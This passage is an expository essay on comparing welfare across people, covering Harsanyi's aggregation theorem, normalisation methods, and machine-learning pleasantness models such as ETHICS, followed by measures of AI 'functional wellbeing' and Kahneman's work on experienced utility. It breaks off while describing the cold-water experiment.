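Both methods also depend on the list of outcomes. If we normalise over only the two outcomes we are choosing between, everyone who isn't indifferent gives 1 to the outcome they prefer and 0 to the other, so adding up the scores is the same as majority rule. The three ways of sharing ten units of pleasure that produced a majority cycle would produce it again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every normalisation of the kind they study can lead to cycles if we normalise afresh for each decision.

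They therefore prefer to normalise over all the decisions that could arise. This also allows a choice of yoghurt to be trivial for Ann but serious for Ben, who has an allergy. But it requires knowing how a vast number of possible outcomes would feel to each person, and how much each possibility should count. They accept that the method would be hard to use, and regard it as a standard of correctness rather than a procedure to follow.

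A fixed list of moderate length avoids the cycles, but the ranking then depends on which outcomes are listed. If we add a fifth outcome, e, which Ann rates 100 and Ben 50, her standard deviation rises to 48.2 and his falls to 44.7. Moving from b to a now gives Ann a gain of 1.97 standard deviations and Ben a loss of 2.24, so b overtakes a. Adding e makes no difference under range normalisation, because nobody's best or worst rating has changed. But if the scale were open-ended and Ben rated e at 200, his score for b would fall from 1 to 0.5, and a would overtake b.

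### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi took a different route to a sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, observe that earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took the adding-up of welfare for granted, and they credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it. His aggregation theorem of 1955 has these premises:

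- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. We can then give outcomes numbers, uᵢ, such that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average, weighted by probability.
- The group's ranking of gambles satisfies the same axioms, with numbers W.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the group ranks them equally. This is the Pareto indifference principle.

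The conclusion is that the group's numbers are a weighted sum of individuals' numbers, plus a constant:

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

If the group also follows the strong Pareto principle, we can take all the weights to be positive.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose outcome p gives Ann 8 and Ben 0, q gives Ann 0 and Ben 8, and r gives both of them 4. A fair coin toss between p and q gives each of them an average of 4, so both are indifferent between the toss and r. The group must then be indifferent too, by Pareto indifference. The toss is worth the average of W(p) and W(q) by the second premise, so W(r) must equal that average. The same reasoning applies to any odds and any number of people. W therefore depends only on the individuals' numbers, and averaging those numbers across outcomes averages W in the same way. Only weighted sums plus a constant have this property.

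The example also shows how demanding the premises are. If the group regards p and q as equally good, it can't prefer r for being more equal. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. If there is one concert ticket, and it would be equally good for Ann or Ben to have it, the premise implies that a coin toss is no better than handing the ticket to Ann. Many people think the toss is fairer, because it gives Ben a chance.

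Another objection, associated with Sen and John Weymark, matters more here. The theorem concerns preferences between gambles, which may not reflect how much pleasure people feel. Suppose we could measure Ann's and Ben's pleasure in a common unit, and that both are cautious, so that each is indifferent between 25 units for certain and an even chance of 100 units or none. Their utility for 25 units must then be halfway between their utilities for 0 and 100. This holds if utility is the square root of pleasure, since 5 is halfway between 0 and 10. With equal weights, an outcome that gives Ann 100 units and Ben none scores 10, and an outcome that gives each of them 36 units scores 12. The second outcome therefore ranks higher by Harsanyi's sum, although it contains 72 units of pleasure and the first contains 100.

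Greaves (2017) argues in *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* that if the meaning of "well-being" doesn't determine exactly which quantity it refers to, Harsanyi has gone as far towards defending the original form of utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask. This does little to help hedonists, who think that well-being refers to pleasure, whatever people's attitudes to risk. To apply Harsanyi's theorem to pleasantness ratings, we would have to assume that people value gambles by their average pleasantness, or ask them about gambles instead.

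### Weights with units

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. If we treat the original ratings of x and y as the numbers in the theorem, doubling Ben's weight reverses the ranking, just as doubling his ratings did, and both rankings satisfy every premise. A welfare rule has to produce a ranking, but the theorem only describes the form of a ranking the group already has.

Harsanyi believed that a broadly utilitarian theory must be true even if nobody's well-being is comparable with anyone else's. Most commentators find this impossible. Some think that his premises contain hidden comparisons, and others think that comparisons are a surprising consequence of his theorem. Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, argues that Harsanyi was right, and that we can see this by treating the weights as dimensional constants, which carry units, rather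 than as pure numbers.

On a grocery bill, three kilos of apples at £2 a kilo and two litres of milk at £1 a litre cost £8. The prices convert kilos and litres into pounds, and we can add the pounds without deciding whether a kilo of apples is more than a litre of milk. If we measure the milk in millilitres, the price becomes £0.001 a millilitre and the bill stays the same. Similarly, Ann's weight converts amounts of her welfare into amounts of overall good, and Ben's weight converts amounts of his. If we double all of Ben's numbers, we halve his weight. Nebel observes in *Utils and Shmutils* that no one scale for well-being is special, just as no one scale for a physical quantity is.

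*Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023) offers a way to avoid Sen's theorem while keeping independence. Sen's argument treats doubling Ben's numbers as only a change of scale. Nebel replaces the numbers with amounts of welfare themselves, and each person can have their own kind of amount, which needn't be comparable with anyone else's. If Ben's gains and losses really double, his situation has changed, and a rule with fixed weights can respond to the change. Applying the rule requires comparing Ben's gains only with the gains he would have had otherwise.

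A market sets the prices of apples and milk, but nothing similar sets the weights. The weights also can't express impartiality. If Ann's weight is in units of good per unit of her welfare and Ben's is in units of good per unit of his, the two weights are neither equal nor unequal, just as £2 a kilo is neither more nor less than £2 a litre. We therefore can't use the weights to say that everyone's pleasure should count equally, or compare them to show that they favour Ann. Nebel's account shows that a weighted sum makes sense without comparisons of pleasure, but it gives us no reason to choose one set of weights over another.

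### Comparing something other than pleasure

In *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, Jean Baccelli, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that the Borda count and normalisation refute the old claim that a group can't rank outcomes without comparing levels or units of welfare. But he argues that dropping the independence of irrelevant alternatives helps only because it allows comparisons between people in some other respect. Arrow himself wrote in 1967 that irrelevant alternatives "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons".

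In the example of the 15 voters, after voter 1's change, voter 1 ranks x three places above z, six others rank x one place above z, and eight rank z one place above x. Under the Borda count, x therefore leads z by 3 + 6 − 8 = 1. Voter 1's three places outweigh the single places of two other voters, so the rule compares units between people, although the units are places in a ranking. Baccelli classes these as comparisons of "other personal data" than welfare.

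Range normalisation measures each person's gain or loss as a share of their range, the distance from their worst outcome to their best. Ann's step from b to a is 95 per cent of her range, and Ben's step from a to b is 100 per cent of his. These percentages stay the same whatever zero and unit we choose for each person's cardinal scale, so we can compare them even if the scales themselves are not comparable. Baccelli counts this as a comparison of welfare, since the percentages come from people's welfare scales.

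Baccelli then shows that a rule of this sort must make the comparison. Suppose we replace everyone's ratings with Borda scores but insist that one person's scores can't be compared with another's. We must then be allowed to stretch each person's gap between x and z separately, so the only usable information is who prefers which. Independence therefore holds again, and so does Arrow's theorem. He concludes that Arrow's theorem means an acceptable rule must compare people's welfare or some other fact about them.

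Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had dismissed the weaker claim, that a rule must compare something, as not very profound, because even choosing a dictator requires comparing something. Baccelli replies that choosing a dictator requires comparing only names, whereas the Borda count and normalisation compare measurable facts about people's preferences. Baccelli adds that these comparisons are structured much like the traditional ones.

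A rule known as egalitarian equivalence compares people by finding, for each person, the fraction of all society's goods that would be exactly as good for them as what they have now. If Ann's fraction is 40 per cent and Ben's is 30 per cent, Ben counts as worse off even if he is more cheerful, because the rule is about fair shares of resources.

A sceptic about pleasure can therefore accept Baccelli's conclusion without contradiction, because places, percentages and fractions are all observable, unlike Ben's pleasure. But each comparison must be justified separately. Egalitarian equivalence can be justified by an idea of fairness about goods. It is harder to justify counting a place in Ann's ranking as much as a place in Ben's, unless we think that a place tends to mark about the same amount of pleasure for each.

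### The unit behind each method

In August 2026 Peter Caradonna and Zachary Raines gave a more precise account of what some of these methods compare. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, they define a common unit as a standard change to the outcome that raises everybody's number by the same amount. If φₜ(x) is outcome x with t units of the change added, then

uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i. Money would be a common unit if another pound always added exactly 1 to each person's number. The change can be more abstract, such as a shift in the probabilities of a gamble.

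Suppose Ann and Ben will both receive the same prize, £0, £50 or £100. From their choices between gambles, Ann's utilities for the prizes are 0, 6 and 10, and Ben's are 0, 2 and 10. Ann would rather have £50 for certain than a 35 per cent chance of £100, which is worth 3.5 to each of them, and Ben would rather have the gamble. The group's ranking depends on the unit:

| Change that counts as equal for both | £50 for certain | 35% chance of £100 | Better |
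|---|---|---|---|
| Moving probability from £0 to £100 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 3.5 + 3.5 = 7 | £50 |
| Moving probability from £0 to £50 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3.5 + 10.5 = 14 | gamble |
| Raising the chance of every prize above £0 in the same proportion | 6 × 2 = 12 | 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25 | gamble |

The first row is range normalisation. Moving one percentage point of probability from the worst prize to the best adds 0.1 to both people's numbers, so the numbers already share a unit. In the second row, moving a percentage point from £0 to £50 adds 0.06 to Ann's number and 0.02 to Ben's. Tripling Ben's numbers makes these equal and gives one of Harsanyi's weighted sums. The proportional change in the third row leads to the product of people's utilities above the worst prize, often called the Nash rule. Because the change multiplies everyone's utility by the same factor, it adds the same amount to the logarithm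 of each person's utility, and adding logarithms ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying utilities. Caradonna and Raines prove that when people's preferences between gambles are varied enough, every common unit leads to a weighted sum, the Nash rule or a mixture of the two.

We can use the same method to see how range and variance normalisation differed on Ann and Ben's ratings of a, b, c and d, if we assume that the ratings also describe their preferences between gambles. Suppose we take some probability from d, which both rate at 0, and divide it between a and b. Under range normalisation, Ann and Ben benefit equally if a receives 95 parts for every 100 that b receives, while under variance normalisation the figure is about 80. We can't determine from their ratings which of these shifts really benefits them equally.

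Caradonna and Raines say that their theory makes no claim about what people actually feel. A planner can use it to determine when it is consistent to treat several people's numbers as if they were in one unit. If more than one unit is available, the planner needs further economic or moral reasons to choose between them.

The common unit has to come from a standard change that everybody welcomes, and sometimes there is no such change. If x and y are the only outcomes, and Ann prefers x while Ben prefers y, no shift in probability pleases them both. Adding an outcome v that both dislike makes a unit possible. Suppose Ann rates x at 9 and y at 4, Ben rates x at 3 and y at 6, and both rate v at 0. Moving two percentage points of probability from v, one to x and one to y, adds 0.13 to Ann's average rating and 0.09 to Ben's. If we count these gains as equal, one of Ben's points is worth about 1.4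 of Ann's. Choosing x over y then gains Ann 5 points, while Ben's loss of 3 is worth about 4.3 of her points, so x ranks above y. But if Ben rates v at 2, the same shift adds only 0.05 to his average. One of his points is then worth 2.6 of Ann's, his loss is worth 7.8, and y ranks above x, although neither has changed their mind about x or y and nobody is proposing v.

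## Models trained to predict how pleasant a situation is

The Borda count and normalisation start from a separate ranking or set of ratings for each person, but some machine-learning researchers start from judgements that people share. For example, almost everyone would find a warm bath more pleasant than a toothache. If people agree about enough comparisons of this kind, researchers can pool them, train a model to reproduce them and use its output as a single pleasantness score for any situation. Since there is only one set of points, nobody has to decide how large Ben's points are relative to Ann's.

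### The ETHICS utilitarianism task

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing how well language models predict widely shared moral judgements. One of its five parts, on utilitarianism, tests whether a model can identify the more pleasant of two situations, because pleasure and pain influence well-being especially strongly.

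Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it. The instructions were to judge from the perspective of a typical person from the US, not by the worker's own tastes. In one pair of scenarios, someone eats either a tasty-looking apple that turns out to be sour or a tasty-looking capsule of laundry detergent.

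Seven other workers then ranked the same scenarios, shown in random order. The researchers kept a set only if a majority agreed with every comparison between adjacent scenarios in its ranking. About 23,000 pairs remained. Roughly 14,000 were for training, and the rest were divided between an ordinary test and a hard test, which contains the pairs that were most difficult for two small models.

The model reads one scenario at a time and gives it a score, U. If people ranked s₁ as more pleasant than s₂, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

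−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability that s₁ is the more pleasant scenario. If s₁ scores 2 points higher than s₂, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If s₁ scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so the loss is largest when the model is confident and wrong. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley-Terry model, and developers commonly use it to train reward models, which score an AI system's responses. When people disagree, it produces a compromise between their judgements. Because each scenario gets one number, the resulting ranking can't contain a cycle.

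A model gets a pair right if it gives the more pleasant scenario the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time. These are some of the original results, in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Word averaging, which ignores word order | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| BERT-large | 74.6 | 49.1 |
| GPT-3, shown a few examples | 73.7 | 64.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5 | 62.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9 | 67.4 |

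Three years later, *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) reported that GPT-4 chose correctly in 88 of 100 hard pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about six points either way. GPT-4 also had a different task. It saw both scenarios together and had to choose the one a normal American would prefer, so it didn't have to give each scenario a score consistent across thousands of pairs.

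Much stronger models have appeared since, but recent papers use the pairs more to study how models work than to find the best one. *Where Paths Split* (2026) uses them to locate the parts of a language model involved in moral reasoning. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests whether reward models give the more pleasant scenario a higher score. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a model that had seen no examples got 70.1 per cent right, and steering it towards consequentialist reasoning raised this to at most 70.7 per cent. Scores on this task depend heavily on the method, so the 70 per cent doesn't mean that models have got worse since GPT-4.

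The strongest evidence for a shared ordering may come from models that nobody trained on the comparisons. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They found the direction along which the embeddings of the ETHICS scenarios varied most, and used the human labels only to learn which end was pleasant and where to set the cutoff. With one OpenAI model, this direction alone ranked 73.9 per cent of pairs correctly, almost as many as BERT-large after training on the whole set. Using 300 directions raised the figure to 81.8 per cent.

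This suggests that ordinary writing already contains much of what people agree on about pleasantness. But Freire and colleagues point out that the choice of scenarios helped produce this result. The workers had written the scenarios to differ in pleasantness, so it is less surprising that pleasantness was the main difference between them.

### Video to Valence

In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to 26,670 silent video clips from Reddit and Instagram, each about 14 seconds long. They called the dataset Video to Valence, where valence means how positive or negative a feeling is.

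Raters, most of them in the US, watched two clips and judged which one "other MTurkers" would find more pleasant. They fell back on their own view only if they were uncertain. They could skip one pair in each batch of 15. The researchers first collected six answers for each pair and stopped there if the raters disagreed too much. Otherwise they collected three more, and kept the pair only if at least eight of the nine raters agreed.

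A video model trained with the same loss as in ETHICS ranked up to 86.7 per cent of the test pairs correctly. It put three or four clips in exactly the right order 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Most of its ability came from earlier training to recognise human actions, without which it ranked only 63.4 per cent of pairs correctly.

The pleasantness rankings seem to follow what viewers reported feeling, although raters were asked about other people and could have agreed only about a stereotype. Someone who dislikes cats, for example, may still expect others to enjoy a kitten video. The researchers had also asked people which of 27 emotions each clip made them feel, and a simple formula using these emotions predicted 89.6 per cent of the pleasantness rankings. Joy alone predicted only 51 per cent, barely better than guessing.

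### Errors and a use in games

Hendrycks and colleagues published some of the scores that RoBERTa-large gave after training, including several odd ones:

| Scored higher | Scored lower |
|---|---|
| "I won $100,000" (15.2) | "I won $101,101" (11.5) |
| "My cup is half full" (0.2) | "My cup is half empty" (−1.7) |
| Seeing lots of starving people (−7.8) | Seeing one starving child (−10.9) |
| Everyone on Earth dying | Being in a severe car accident |

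The first row is a mistake on any reading, since the same person would rather have the larger prize. The last row may not be a mistake, because the workers had ranked scenarios by how pleasant they were for the person in them, and a sudden death might be less unpleasant for that person than a bad crash. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a failure to respond to the number of people affected, which it would be if the score measured everyone's welfare. Similarly, saving 1,000 lives scored 8.8 and saving a million scored 9.3. Saving a million does a thousand times as much good, but the rescuer's own pleasure could hardly grow that much.

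The same question arises when the model's ranking is more appealing. The model gave a score of −4.6 to pulling a lever so that a train would hit one person instead of three, and −7.9 to doing nothing. The paper describes this as in keeping with utilitarianism. But if the scores measure the narrator's feelings, pulling the lever could score higher because the narrator would feel worse after doing nothing, whatever happened to the people on the track.

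Pleasantness scores have also guided an agent's actions. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built a test from 25 text adventure games and marked the harmful and helpful actions in their source code. Their basic agent used a language model to propose actions and chose between them using Q, a learned estimate of how much each would help it progress in the game. The researchers subtracted 10 from Q whenever a second model judged an action immoral, which in effect banned the action.

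The main version used a model trained on the commonsense-morality part of ETHICS. In another version, the researchers instead used one trained on the pleasantness pairs and banned any action that scored below −1.92. They chose this threshold so that the ban would wrongly catch 10 per cent of the acceptable actions in a test set, and it doesn't mark the line between pleasure and pain.

| Agent | Harm to others per episode | Progress through the games |
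|---|---|---|
| No ban | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Ban based on commonsense morality | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Ban based on pleasantness | 2.44 | 3.96% |

The harm figure adds up the severity of an agent's harmful acts, each rated from 1 for minor wrongs such as trespassing to 3 for acts such as killing. The pleasantness ban reduced harm by about a fifth and the morality ban by about two fifths. For the gravest acts, however, the pleasantness ban had the lower average severity total, at 0.040 per episode compared with 0.054 under the morality ban.

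One likely explanation is that the pleasantness model had learned how situations feel to the narrator. Stealing a purse may be pleasant for the thief, so a low pleasantness score is a poor way to identify theft. Killing someone is horrible to imagine from almost any point of view. In a separate test, the researchers measured how often each model rated a randomly chosen immoral action as worse than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The morality model did so 72.5 per cent of the time and the pleasantness model 59.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

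### What happens to disagreement

The two datasets had very different standards for agreement. The table shows how often a pair would be kept if each rater independently gave the more popular answer with some fixed probability. For ETHICS, it assumes that the writer gave the popular answer and that the set has only two scenarios.

| Share of people who give the popular answer | Kept in ETHICS (at least 4 of 7) | Kept in Video to Valence (at least 8 of 9) |
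|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4% |
| 70% | 87% | 20% |
| 90% | over 99% | 77% |

Video to Valence therefore discards most pairs on which a large minority disagrees. ETHICS would keep many of them, but its labels record only the majority's answer. In both cases, the training data gives one correct answer for each pair and doesn't show that some people would have chosen the other.

*JETHICS*, a Japanese version of ETHICS (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025), suggests that people can disagree a lot about well-being when they answer for themselves. Workers wrote pairs of situations and said which gave greater well-being, then three or four others checked each label using their own idea of well-being. Their agreement had a kappa of only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be misleadingly low if nearly everyone gives the same answer, but the same kind of check produced values between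 0.59 and 0.78 in the other parts of the dataset.

Takeshita and Rzepka find the low figure unsurprising, because well-being is so subjective, and say that excluding examples on which the checkers were split preserved the dataset's quality. GPT-4o correctly answered 93.4 per cent of a sample of the remaining pairs. The exclusions make the labels more reliable, but they also mean that this figure measures only how well GPT-4o predicts judgements that people share.

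Mazeika and colleagues treated disagreement differently in their companion dataset of emotions, where they kept the whole spread of answers for each clip and trained models to predict it. One clip amused 79 per cent of viewers, made 14 per cent feel awkward and made 7 per cent feel pain on someone else's behalf. They used the stricter method for pleasantness because they wanted clear-cut comparisons. They warn that neither dataset describes how particular individuals or people from a broad range of cultures would feel.

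Discarding disputed pairs removes the problem of comparing people from the data without solving it. If Ann prefers a concert to a film and Ben prefers the film, the pair will probably be discarded, although we wanted a welfare rule for cases like this. The data also lack conflicts of interest, even between people with the same tastes. Everyone may agree that a concert is more pleasant than a wait in the rain, but this doesn't settle whether Ann should get the only ticket while Ben waits outside. Raters judge only one person's pleasure in each scenario, so they never have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

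### From one person's score to a welfare ordering

To rank outcomes with such a model, we could describe each person's situation, score the descriptions separately and combine the scores. The ETHICS score then works like Harsanyi's function V with everyone's psychological characteristics set to those of a typical American. The model may take into account that Ben hates Mozart if the description mentions it, but otherwise Ben gets the score of a typical concertgoer.

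If we accept this assumption, we can compare levels of pleasure between people, because one ordering covers all the scenarios, whoever is in them. This is enough for the worst-off rule but not for the utilitarian sum, which also depends on how much more pleasant one scenario is than another.

In the training formula, the difference between two scenarios' scores determines the probability of each answer. The size of the difference therefore shows how predictable the answer is, but not how much more pleasant one scenario is than the other. Nearly everyone would rather find £11 than £10, so these scenarios should have very different scores, although the extra pound adds little pleasure. A concert and a film may divide people evenly and so get similar scores, even if each person cares a great deal which they attend.

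Throwing out disagreement makes the score differences even harder to interpret. If a model already ranks every pair correctly, spreading the scores further apart always reduces its loss. For example, doubling a difference from 2 to 4 cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. The final size of the differences then depends on technical choices, such as when to stop training.

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons for collecting comparisons instead of numerical ratings. The first, a sensible practical one, is that a coarse scale would make it hard to separate situations that are almost equally good. For the second, they cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that utilities are fixed only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. That result depends on preferences between gambles, but the study's participants didn't judge any gambles. To apply it, the researchers would have had to ask, for example,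 whether a sour apple for certain is better than a coin toss between a sweet apple and a mouthful of detergent.

Even if we had utilities of this kind, the argument wouldn't rule out ratings. Temperature in Celsius also has an arbitrary zero and unit, and people often train models to predict it. Answers about gambles would also partly reflect attitudes to risk, the difficulty Sen and Weymark raised for Harsanyi.

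### The functional wellbeing of AI models

In the studies above, models predict what people find pleasant. *AI Wellbeing* (2026), from the research organisation Center for AI Safety, instead examines which experiences AI models treat as good or bad for themselves. Mazeika, Hendrycks and their co-authors use "functional wellbeing" for behaviour that resembles the signs of positive or negative welfare in beings that can feel.

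The researchers tested 56 language models. They made models choose between experiences, asked them how they were doing, measured how positive their replies sounded and looked at whether they used a stop button to end an interaction. They report that these measures agree more closely in larger models. On the study's website, Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* gives average scores for 18 kinds of interaction, including these:

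| Interaction | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Legal and compliance tasks | +0.13 |
| Handling nonsensical input | −0.04 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Attempts to bypass the model's safeguards | −1.63 |

The zero point separates positive experiences from negative ones. Choices between experiences aren't enough to locate it, because a model might prefer coding to legal work while finding both good or both bad. Locating it also requires evidence that connects the scores to a neutral state. The finding that models try to end bad experiences when they can supports the idea that the zero marks a real change in behaviour.

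The Center for AI Safety also publishes an AI Wellbeing Index, which compares models on a fixed set of interactions. A model's score is the share of these interactions in which it doesn't have a confidently negative experience. The Center's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that, among the leading models in the study, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest. Smaller models generally scored better than larger ones from the same family.

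The index needs much less information than a comparison of total wellbeing. Suppose one model scores 3, 2, 1 and −1 in four interactions, and another scores 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Leaving aside the condition about confidence, 75 per cent of the first model's experiences are non-negative, compared with 100 per cent of the second's. If we multiply the second model's scores by 100, its total rises from 0.6 to 60, above the first model's 5, but both percentages stay the same. The index therefore only requires zero to mean the same for both models, without a common unit or a comparison of levels. The head-count rule that List discussed uses the same information to count people below neutral.

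For the same reason, the index can't show which model has more wellbeing overall. A model that is mildly content in nine interactions and in agony in the tenth scores 90 per cent, while one that is delighted in eight out of ten and slightly bored in the other two scores 80 per cent. The Center for AI Safety calls larger models "less happy", but the index shows only that a smaller share of their experiences is non-negative.

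The result also depends on where the zero lies. Eight of the 18 average scores on the website are positive, but 13 would be if the true neutral point were −0.4, and only seven would be if it were +0.2. An error that moved the zero for one model but not for another could change their order on the index. Developers train models to talk about themselves in different ways, so a complaint or a use of the stop button may not indicate the same state in each model.

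Because only "confidently" negative experiences count against a model, its score also depends on how clear the measurements are. Suppose two models each have 40 negative experiences in 100 interactions, but the measurements are clear enough to identify 30 of them in one model and only 15 in the other. The models would then score 70 and 85 per cent. If the measures agree less in smaller models, fewer of those models' bad experiences may count as confidently negative, which would make them look happier in the comparison by size.

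Some of the results could come from the models' knowledge of what humans find pleasant instead of from a state of the models' own. The researchers trained "euphorics", texts and images that models strongly prefer to other inputs. Although the training used only the models' choices, euphorics also made the models' descriptions of their own state and their other replies more positive. The researchers take this as evidence that the measures share an underlying cause. But one of the texts describes warm sunlight, fresh bread and laughing friends, and models reported seeing kittens and smiling faces in images that look like noise to people. Language models also represent what humans find pleasant, as Freire and colleagues found.

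Other evidence is harder to explain this way. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites research by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who found a "pain direction" in the internal activity of 25 models. This direction responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. The paper treats functional welfare as a factor in how safely a model acts, and sets aside whether it gives the model moral status.

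These measurements don't show whether a model feels anything. The Center for AI Safety says current systems are "not necessarily conscious" and takes no position on whether they are. A model could avoid some interactions and seek out others without experiencing anything. A score of +2.30 would then describe its behaviour but not an amount of felt pleasure, so a hedonist who counts only felt pleasure would have nothing to add to a total.

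Some philosophers think that wellbeing doesn't require such feelings. In a separate work also titled *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that certain agents built from language models have wellbeing, whether or not they are conscious. Their argument combines leading theories of belief, desire and pleasure with leading theories of wellbeing. If they are right, a model's interests could belong in a welfare ordering even if it feels nothing, but we would still need a way to compare those interests with Ann's and Ben's.

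## Whether a pleasantness judgement measures how well someone's life goes

A pleasantness judgement can mislead us about a person's welfare even when we aren't comparing them with anyone else. Ann's rating of a holiday may not accurately reflect how much pleasure she felt. Even an accurate rating would leave out anything other than pleasure that makes her life go well.

### Felt, remembered, predicted and chosen

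Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish several senses of utility. If Ann takes a holiday, her predicted utility is her belief beforehand about how it will feel. Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels at the time, and remembered utility is her later evaluation of the whole holiday. Instant and remembered utility are both kinds of experienced utility, meaning pleasure and pain, which is what Bentham meant by utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in her choices, such as whether to go again, and most economists now use "utility" in this sense.

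Experienced utility and decision utility can differ. In one of the paper's examples, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. An economist who relied on his choices would conclude that the shock made no difference to him.

People with normal memories also make mistakes about their own pleasure. In two experiments that Kahneman ran with Jackie Snell, participants couldn't predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yoghurt or music would change over a week of repeated consumption. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) argues that such forecasts are systematically wrong because people underestimate how far they will get used to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about.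 The workers who ranked scenarios for the ETHICS dataset had to imagine how each would feel, so their rankings may contain the same errors.

### Adding up a person's moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin work out what we would have to assume for the area under Edgeworth's curve of pleasure to measure a person's happiness over a period. Their starting point is a profile, which gives a person's instant utility at every time during an episode, with 0 as neutral. Apart from a technical requirement of continuity, they use three conditions:

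- Adding a neutral period to a profile doesn't change its total utility.
- Raising instant utility at any time doesn't lower the total.
- If we join two profiles end to end, replacing one of them with a profile that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

They prove that these conditions hold if and only if we can rank profiles by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the rating at time t and v is a function that never decreases and is 0 at neutral. We need v because the ratings may show only which moments are better. Suppose Ann can have an hour at 6 or two and a half hours at 3. If we take the ratings at face value, the longer pleasure is better, by 7.5 to 6. But if an hour at 6 is as good as three hours at 3, then v(6) is three times v(3), and the shorter pleasure is better, by 3 to 2.5.

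A further condition lets us drop v and add up the ratings themselves. It requires that raising two profiles by the same number of points for the same length of time doesn't change their order. This amounts to assuming that a step from 2 to 3 adds as much as a step from 6 to 7.

Ratings of individual moments have to meet strict requirements. They must cover everything that affects how a moment feels, including tiredness, hope and memories of what came before. Ann must also use the scale in the same way throughout her life, which Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin think is unlikely if we compare her experiences as a baby with those as an adult. Neutral must also always mean the same feeling. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, doubts that it does, since someone who becomes rich enough to eat caviar may no longer get the same pleasure from tuna. Kahneman, Wakker and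 Sarin had already replied to this kind of worry with the example of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other. If you keep a hand in each, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold, so the neutral feeling is the same even though different temperatures now produce it.

Mitrouchev finds it more troubling that the order of moments makes no difference to the total. In his example, John plays football and then has a beer, rating them 6 and 7. If he drinks the beer first, he rates it 5 and the football −3, because he is running on a full stomach. The totals are 13 and 2, so order seems to matter. But the example rearranges events, and the theory only implies that rearranging feelings leaves the total unchanged. John's total changes because swapping the events gives him different feelings.

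The reply is less convincing when applied to whole lives. If one life rises from misery to joy and another falls from joy to misery, and both contain the same feelings for the same lengths of time, many people would still prefer the rising life. A hedonist can say that these people are adding the hope that usually comes with improvement and the regret that comes with decline, although both are already included in the feelings being compared. Someone who allows for this and still prefers the rising life has rejected the third condition, and more accurate ratings wouldn't change their mind.

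### The cold-water experiment

Researchers usually ask about pleasure after the event, so people have to summarise it from memory. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, describe an earlier study in which participants judged episodes from lists of discomfort ratings made every five minutes. Participants judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort.

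| Discomfort | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 | Worse episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 | longer |
| Average | 5 | 4.75 | shorter |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 | shorter |

The last row is the peak-end rule, which predicts that people judge an episode by its most intense moment and its final one. The rule gives no weight to duration, so adding a milder ending can make people rate a painful episode less badly.

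Researchers tested whether people would choose more pain for themselves by asking 32 male students to put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand spent 60 seconds at 14°C and then another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most participants found less painful but still unpleasant. Half had the short trial first. All the students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

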